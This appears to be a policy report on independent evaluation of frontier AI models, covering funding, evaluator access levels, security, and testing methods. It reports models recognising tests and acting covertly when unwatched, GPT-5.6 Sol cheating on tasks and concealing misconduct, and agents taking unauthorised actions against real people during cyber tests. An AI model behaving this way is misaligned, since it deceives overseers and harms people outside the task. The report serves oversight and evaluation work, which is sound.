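A levy would make developers fund evaluations without letting each one pay its own evaluator. The American accounting oversight board gets most of its money this way, from a fee on listed companies and brokers. In the EU, the Commission charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. That fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake because several frontier developers have lost money for years. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem. At 0.1%, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year, enough for more than 30 evaluations like Kestrel's.

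The usual objections to a levy are that it requires legislation and that companies would lobby over both the rate and how the money is spent. A voluntary pool could start sooner, but careless companies could decline to join.

Insurers have sometimes paid for safety testing because it saves them money. Fire insurers in Chicago backed an electrical testing laboratory in the 1890s that became Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies appliances. An insurer that covered AI developers against lawsuits might demand an evaluation and charge more if the results were bad. This could work for common, moderately expensive harms, such as a model that gives customers dangerous medical advice. It is much less promising for catastrophes. Insurers price a risk from past claims, and there are none for a pandemic that began with a chatbot. They also limit what they will pay, so losses beyond the limit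 give them no reason to investigate.

### The Gujarat experiment

Unusually good evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to get a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution board.

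The regulators, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite the system's many safeguards. Auditors needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could ban an auditor for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing one properly cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

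Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution board. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
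- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

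To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept it. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Reporting was even less accurate for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to a summary that Duflo and colleagues wrote for policymakers. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

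Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the policy summary. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

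Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a fixed fee and no checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who is checked but needs to be rehired still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

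### How far the result carries over to AI

According to the paper, its findings may not hold in other sectors. The policy summary describes similar results elsewhere as a reasonable expectation, provided that each sector adapts the reforms. For AI, the paper's caution seems right, mainly because of the third change. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, but equally competent AI evaluators may get very different scores from the same model because one is better at elicitation. The evaluator who found the more dangerous ability could then lose a bonus that depends on agreeing with the second team.

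Gujarat also had more auditors to assign. Forty-two firms took part in the first year, and any of them could measure the pollution from a textile plant. If a developer needs tests for biological weapons risks, a random draw among all AI evaluators would usually pick someone unqualified. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant, but no US authority has a comparable power over a frontier model that gets a bad evaluation.

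AI evaluators also have different motives from Gujarat's auditors, who sold cheap certificates that nobody expected to be true. AI evaluators care about their scientific reputations, and several take no fees. The main thing a developer can withhold from them is access. Random assignment would help with access, but a central fund would do little for evaluators that charge nothing.

Some of the design would still transfer quite easily. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests with the same model, prompts and tools, which would at least catch invented results and coding errors. A funder could set a minimum price based on the real cost of the work. A developer offered Kestrel's $590,000 evaluation for $50,000 should ask which tests would be left out. Gujarat's experience also suggests that certificates and rotation rules won't keep auditors honest while companies still choose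 and pay them.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Perhaps ten to twenty organisations in the world can carry out a demanding hands-on evaluation of a frontier model. The lower figure counts those that have publicly done one or that frontier developers have engaged to do one: five non-profits (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce and Redwood Research), three companies (Irregular, Goodfire and Accenture), and the British and American government institutes. The upper figure allows for university groups, newer firms and other countries' institutes. For any single risk the choice is much smaller, often three or four, and a developer cannot simply hire a government institute.

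Whether this is enough depends on how many models the rules cover. Suppose that 15 developers, the most that the Code's drafters expected, each release three models a year that need outside evaluation for all four named risks. At 120 working days each, as in Kestrel's budget, those 180 evaluations would need about 100 people full-time. A field of a few hundred could just about manage that, if the right specialists were free when needed. But the drafters also warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Evaluating 300 models a year would need about 650 people, which is more than the whole field had at the start of 2026. Embedded evaluation would need still more, since Charnock and colleagues want it to run continuously.

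More money would help, but METR's $71 million suggests that money is not the main constraint on the leading organisations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. For instance, an audit team can't properly check how a developer trained a large model unless someone on the team has trained one. Frontier companies want to hire most of the people who could fill these roles, usually for more than a non-profit can pay.

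The EU required new assessments of medical devices before there were enough assessors to do them. After the PIP breast implant scandal, its 2017 regulation on medical devices required stricter checks and made every notified body, as the assessors are called, apply for designation again. Devices certified under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Many manufacturers had added to the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, and in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others.

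Patients kept their devices, but many of those devices stayed on the market for years longer under rules the EU itself had judged too weak. Manufacturers who had paid early for the stricter assessment got little advantage from it.

A shortage of AI evaluators would probably have a less visible effect, because outside evaluations would be skipped without moving deadlines or taking products off the market. The Code lets a developer go ahead if it has searched properly and found no evaluator. The AI Office could spot a shortage early by counting how often developers use this exemption, and for which risks.

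Lawmakers could also match the demand for evaluations to the supply of evaluators by starting with the few most capable models and widening the requirement as more evaluators qualify. Illinois has allowed some time by not requiring its first audits until 2028, and existing audit firms can learn fairly quickly to check whether a company followed its own framework. Training people to test models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks will take longer, so funding for it needs to start well before any law makes those tests compulsory.

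## What access evaluators get and need

Kestrel, the fictional non-profit, has 20 working days to find out whether Larch Lite could break into a company's network if a criminal left it running over a weekend. With an ordinary customer account, Kestrel could give Larch Lite hacking tasks and count its successes. If the model failed a task, Kestrel would not know whether it lacked the skill, declined to use it or was blocked by one of the developer's filters. To tell these apart, Kestrel needs access that customers don't have.

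Evaluators call access "black-box" if they can only query a model and read its output, and "white-box" if they can also inspect its weights and internal activity. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals. It treats information about the model and time to test it as separate matters, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another.

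### From queries to staff interviews

Querying a model shows evaluators how it responds to the prompts they try. A single success proves that the model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of what users might type. Ordinary accounts also limit how many queries a customer can send, which may leave evaluators with too few answers for reliable statistics.

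Output probabilities help an evaluator estimate how often a model would do something rare. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and it gives every possible continuation a probability before picking one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 1,000. An evaluator who asks 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate how often it occurs from a few queries. This works best for short answers. The outcome of a hacking task that lasts for days depends on many thousands of choices, so the evaluator still has to run the whole task repeatedly.

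The raw chain of thought can show why a model gave the answer it did. A model that fails a hacking task may have written that it was stuck, or that it should avoid looking too capable. If the model refused the task, the evaluator needs the helpful-only version, with the developer's filters switched off, to find out what it could have done. Some evaluators also ask for checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which can show when an ability first appeared.

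Even a model that refuses nothing may perform below its limits because it hasn't been trained on the task. Training it further on the evaluator's own examples gives a better estimate of the most it could do. This also shows what a customer intent on misuse could get by retraining the model. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting evaluators train a model further whenever users can.

All these methods rely on the model's output. White-box access lets an evaluator look for things the output doesn't show, such as signs that the model has detected a test. The evaluator can read activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and gradients, which measure how its output would change if each weight changed slightly. The evaluator can also alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In models with public weights, such alterations have revealed dangerous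 abilities that ordinary prompts did not.

Documents let an evaluator check the developer's claims and understand the circumstances in which people will use the model. Knowing how much virology is in the training data helps the evaluator decide what to test for. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, may explain why the model refuses to answer a question. Full reports of internal tests can show whether the company has published only the results of tests run with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

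Evaluators can use interviews to learn things nobody wrote down, such as whether a control works in practice or whether a team had doubts about a launch. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on such non-public evidence. The value of an interview depends on the questions and the candour of the person answering, so interviews are best used alongside documents or tests that could contradict them.

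### The Code's terms

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice says what a model evaluation team should have:

- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chain of thought, activations, gradients and raw output scores, and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information suited to the risk and the method, such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results
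- adequate computing, including enough to repeat tests
- enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most risks and methods

The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" are vague, and there is disagreement about how far the list helps outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the terms on activations and gradients as covering in-house evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues use the same appendix to work out what outside evaluators should get. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by having its contract list each item it will receive.

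### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make "appropriate" more precise. They match these to the Code's three standards for good methods: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, direct access to the filters |
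| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
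| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Larch Lite's new ability to work unattended for days would put it at level 2. Kestrel might not need everything in that column. If customers can't retrain the model, letting evaluators train it further matters less than letting them see how the filters respond during an attack. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a company can offer one level of access to the model and a different level of information.

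One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, evaluators who are short of time can use output probabilities to get steadier results from fewer runs. But documents, however many, are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. White-box tests have a better chance of finding one. Hundreds of pages are also of little use to a team that has only a week to read them and run its tests.

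A longer evaluation has a drawback too. The developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that customers get a noticeably different version from the one the evaluators tested. The two sides could agree beforehand which changes would require repeating the evaluation.

### Where recent evaluations fall

Some well-known evaluations have not reached level 1. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A team can run its existing tests in that time, but it has little time to write new ones or to fix and rerun those that fail.

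METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 came much closer. It included access to the models' raw chain of thought, and METR set an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, about 20 working days. METR's information about how the companies monitor their own agents also went beyond level 1.

The British and American government institutes have had something like level 2 access when testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their filters, the scores the filters assigned, design details and known weaknesses. OpenAI shared less in a 2025 evaluation by METR, when it only attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal test results.

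According to Charnock and colleagues, by January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, and no company seemed to have given outsiders more than 20 business days of access. An Apollo Research team has since received more time and is spending four months inside OpenAI. White-box tests may follow, since Goodfire, another member of OpenAI's first group, specialises in studying models' internals. Anyone with enough computing power can already run such tests without permission on models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's. However, the weights do not come with the training data or the developer's internal results, so evaluators still have only partial access.

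The paper relies on public information, and some companies may have given more access than they disclosed. It argues that every frontier company could offer level 2 now. That seems right, because companies have already offered most of the parts of level 2 separately.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have more than black-box access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a black-box evaluation and might then deceive its users.

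In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests. Deleting passages where the model speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, adding such passages cut the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have edited the reasoning.

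Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied its Claude Mythos Preview model with tools that interpret activations and found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned the possibility in only 0.8%. A newer tool that translates activations into text found such signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

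Apollo Research asks for three things:

1. Evaluators should get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, further training, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations.
2. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. Outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

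There are reasons for caution about the evidence. The figures for unwritten awareness differ partly because of the tool used, and nobody can check them against what a model actually recognised. Suppressing an internal pattern might also disturb something else in the model, making it behave badly for reasons unrelated to the test. Apollo Research itself would benefit from deeper access, since it specialises in detecting deception and is building a tool to monitor AI agents.

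These doubts weaken the third request least. If a developer's risk report relies on an experiment that altered the model's activations, an outsider who can only query the model can't check the result, however good or bad the method is. The developer could keep the internals private by running further experiments that the evaluator designs, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run them properly and report all of them.

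Apollo Research and Charnock and colleagues also disagree about what the Code's terms mean. Apollo Research counts activations as part of the state of the art, while Charnock and colleagues put them at level 3, among the "more innovative" methods. Until the AI Office gives guidance, a developer that wants to keep its model's internals closed can cite Charnock and colleagues' reading.

### Embedded evaluators

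Levels 1 to 3 describe access for a time-limited test. An embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can see a model much earlier. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best documented. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. They have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture,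 and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The company compares this with banking, where regulators post resident examiners in the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, however, while METR is there by invitation. Because METR's access matches the risk team's, it may not see information that managers keep from that team. In their September open letter, the evaluators asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, which could be broader.

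Two rival chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, supported the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place outside auditors inside leading AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI had not announced a plan by mid-October. Its pilot followed in November, but the stays are short. A six-week visit is long enough to examine one set of tests thoroughly but poorly suited to following a model's development from early training to release.

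Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard yet for how much an embedded evaluator should see. It thinks embedded evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. It also plans to have them check its published measurements, such as how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

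Access alone doesn't make an evaluation good. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Even experts with deep access can be unsure how to interpret the evidence. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

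### Theft, leaks and busy staff

Developers worry most about theft of their weights. A thief could run the model without monitoring, strip out its refusals and pass it on, and the developer could never recall it. More limited access also carries risks. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used output probabilities to recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That is far from stealing a whole model, but it showed that output probabilities can reveal something about a model's design.

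An evaluator who breaks a model's safeguards ends up with a list of ways to break them. An attacker who obtained that list or a helpful-only model could use it in an attack. People who evaluate several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Evaluators' own security is a fair concern. METR (2026) called the two attacks it disclosed in August near-misses. In the second, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. Models being tested can also reach real systems outside the test environment. Anthropic found that this had happened in cyberattack tests run without the usual filters and monitoring. It now plans tighter control over the test environments of third parties such as its partner Irregular, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

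Most of these risks have known remedies, many of them from other industries.

Evaluators can run white-box tests, such as reading activations or retraining a model, through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive work, they can go to the developer's office. Either way, the developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model, so the risk of theft is a much stronger argument against sharing weights than against white-box testing.

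A developer can limit each person's access by splitting duties, so that whoever attacks the safeguards never sees the training data, and by issuing accounts that expire when the work ends. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

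A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, can run an evaluator's tests on a developer's model without either side seeing everything the other has supplied. It isn't yet practical for every evaluation, because large computations remain inefficient and both parties may have to be online at once.

Logs of who opened which file make misuse easier to trace. But a log that also recorded evaluators' prompts and the model's answers would break the Code's commitment not to store evaluators' tests without their permission. The log could leave out the prompts and answers, or a third party could hold it and open it only if a breach is suspected.

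The burden on staff is harder to remove because skilled people must set up each of these safeguards. It should fall over time, though, since a developer that has built a secure interface for one evaluator can offer it to the next.

Not every evaluation needs every precaution. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match precautions to risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Their matrix sets six types of access, ranging from queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

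- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

Each combination gets an indicative severity rating. The framework then lists technical, procedural and contractual precautions for the developer, the evaluator or both to take. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models and evaluators outside government. Its severity ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of actual breaches, few of which are public.

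A developer can use such a matrix to refuse access, but it has to give specific reasons. If Larch Lite's developer worries that output probabilities would help a competitor reconstruct the model, it can limit how many of them Kestrel receives or have Kestrel work on site. A general appeal to security would not be a good reason to withhold the system prompt as well.

### Researchers without an invitation

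Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, with safeguards on and no access to the model's internals, and they agree to the same terms of service as everyone else. Those terms usually forbid bypassing safeguards or producing dangerous material, but a realistic test of the safeguards may require trying both.

A company can respond to an outside evaluation by closing the evaluator's account. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work. A researcher who depends on an account for other projects may decide that a test isn't worth the risk of losing it.

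Legal action is less common but potentially more serious. American laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks were not written with chatbots in mind. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main hacking law. But it is unclear whether a test for racial bias counts as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the law on digital locks, partly because the account bans they complained of were imposed under companies' terms, not that law.

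In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors proposed that developers offer two "safe harbours". Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such tests, or would at least give them a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support.

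One objection is that criminals could also claim to be researchers. A company can't tell from monitoring alone whether a user asking for help with a weapon is a researcher or a criminal, and delaying a ban until someone has investigated could be dangerous. Universities or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance, but a company that knows which accounts belong to testers could make its model behave more carefully for them. An appeal after the ban avoids this problem and lets the company judge people by what they did, including whether they reported the flaw and kept dangerous output to themselves.

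The Code of Practice contains a partial safe harbour. Signatories commit to giving some outside evaluators free access after a model's release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. But the developer chooses them from those who apply, using its own published criteria. Someone like Southen would still need to be chosen to be sure of protection.

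## Testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour

Kestrel now has access to Larch Lite and 20 working days to use it, but it still has to turn a general worry about hackers into something it can measure. Evaluators follow much the same procedure for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control:

1. Describe a route from the model to the harm.
2. Write down a claim about the model that a test could prove wrong.
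3. Choose or build tasks that test the claim.
4. Get the model's best performance on those tasks.
5. Run them and read what the model did.
6. Compare the result with a threshold, or with what people can do.
7. State what the result leaves open.

### Routes to harm and measurable claims

In Kestrel's weekend scenario, a criminal with little skill uses one employee's stolen password to attack a small company's network. Kestrel turns this into the claim that Larch Lite, with no human help and about $50 of computing per attempt, can take over such a network at least 10% of the time.

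A model with a 10% success rate can still be useful to a criminal, who can attack many companies. At that rate, 22 attempts, costing about $1,100 in total, give a 90% chance of at least one success. If Kestrel had set the threshold at 50%, it could have passed a model that criminals would already find useful. Kestrel also sets the threshold before it sees any results, so that nobody can move it afterwards. In 2024, the AI Security Institute described this as a long-term goal, with a set of tests for each dangerous ability and the results that would count as crossing the threshold fixed in advance.

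| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | A novice gets expert help from the model | A criminal leaves an AI agent running in a company's network | Agents automate AI research, or copy themselves and run without permission |
| Measurable claim | Novices with the model do better than novices with a search engine | The agent takes over a small network unaided | The agent completes software tasks that take skilled people many hours |
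| Typical tasks | Questions, probing by experts, studies with volunteers | Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Long programming and research tasks |
| Comparison | People without the model | Time experts need, earlier models | Time skilled people need, the developer's threshold |

Biology is the hardest of the three to test realistically, because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. They instead use harmless stand-ins, such as a laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. The AI Security Institute warns that they must check with specialists that success at the stand-in predicts success at the dangerous task. If the scenario involves a novice, the questions should sound like a novice's, because an expert's precise question may get a much better answer than a beginner's would.

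In 2025, METR evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could lead to loss of control through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model spreads and runs copies of itself. It assessed both using the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. Time horizon is only indirectly related to the harm, but a model that fails about half of three-hour tasks seems unlikely to run a research programme alone.

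### Tasks and baselines

Evaluators can test many abilities quickly or a few thoroughly. In quick tests, a second AI model grades written answers against experts' marking schemes, and the evaluators check its grades against human ones. In thorough tests, specialists spend days probing the model, or volunteers attempt tasks with and without it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, and a worrying result led to one or two weeks of more manual work, then to several weeks of intensive testing if necessary. This saves effort, but if a quick test misses a dangerous ability, evaluators won't go on to run the more thorough one. The institute called it an open question how far the quicker tests could replace the more intensive ones.

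A model's score also needs a human baseline. For its collection of short hacking tasks, the institute timed human experts on just over a third and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them. Small choices also affect the comparison, such as whether participants may use the internet. Paying participants for doing well matters too, because bored participants make the model look better than it is.

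Even good tasks become too easy as models improve. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* When a model completes every task, evaluators learn only that it can do at least the hardest one, and they need to build harder ones.

### Elicitation

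An AI agent works through a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after mistakes. A poor harness can make a capable model fail. On long hacking tasks, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier work so that the model kept the important details.

The amount of computing a model may use also has a large effect on its results. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually limit how many a model may use on a task. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. On its shorter tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and it states that this understates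 what they can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 failed at least some of its attempts at one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task every time without the limit.

The Code of Practice sets two minimum conditions for elicitation. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario, and they must match the tools and software customers are likely to use with it. For Kestrel, the first condition means trying at least the harnesses that criminals could download. Its budget covers five set-ups, so it can vary the harness and see whether the score changes.

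Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If Kestrel refines its prompts on the same 40 tasks it later uses to score the model, the prompts may work only on those tasks. The usual remedy is to develop the prompts on one set of tasks and test the model on another.

### Running the tests safely

Giving a hacking agent realistic tools during an evaluation can put other people's computers at risk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those tests. In one case Anthropic's Mythos 5, with its safety filters off, tried to trick a real programmer.

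The agents had internet access because real attackers have it. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack, so evaluators should report whether the agents had access.

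### What the Code means by rigour

Under the Code, a rigorous evaluation has internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of flaws in the method. Samwald and colleagues list ways to show this, including using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, keeping test items out of the training data and closely reading what the model did. If Larch Lite fails because a file is missing from Kestrel's test network, the result lacks internal validity.

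External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Even a perfectly run test on a network with no defences would be a poor guide to how well the model could attack a bank. Kestrel can support external validity by using several different networks and listing how each differs from a real company's.

An evaluation is reproducible if someone else using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. Publishing everything would allow this, but the tasks may then end up in the next model's training data and lose their value as tests. The Code allows evaluators to release the material securely to the AI Office instead, or to have another team repeat the work.

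### OpenAI's advice on testing agents

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to decide what kind of claim they want to support before they choose a set-up.

- To find out how much a model can do, use the strongest realistic harness and budget.
- To compare models, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them, and use the same harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand.
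- To test safeguards, use the strongest attack that the expected attacker could realistically make.

Kestrel should therefore not present a score from a standard harness as the limit of Larch Lite's ability. It also shouldn't claim that Larch Lite beats a rival if it tuned the harness for only one of them. Too large a budget can also mislead by making an attack look easier or more severe than it would be for the attacker in the scenario.

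Under the playbook, evaluators should report the claim, the kind of tasks, the exact system they tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for misleading results. When a model can try repeatedly, they should also consider reporting the expected cost of one success. If Larch Lite succeeds one time in ten at $50 an attempt, a success costs about $500, which is more informative than the 10% success rate alone.

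This is mostly good advice, though it comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators test. The company also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its programming tool. That makes weak elicitation less likely, but evaluators should still try other harnesses, because attackers will. The playbook does not settle how to test a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people unprompted.

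### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June that focused on loss of control. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a guide to using Codex and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran the model on its standard set of software tasks, intending to estimate the model's time horizon.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of doing the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

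| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on the developer's figures more than one might expect from an outside evaluation.

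METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misconduct and told METR, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. This inference works only if worse behaviour is about as easy to detect. METR acknowledges this and says it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. It adds that an evaluation just before release cannot settle the question, and that doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

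OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it did not change any of its conclusions. But it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks because hacking puzzles test only one skill at a time. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", involves 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the institute had planted a way in, and the network was small and weakly defended.

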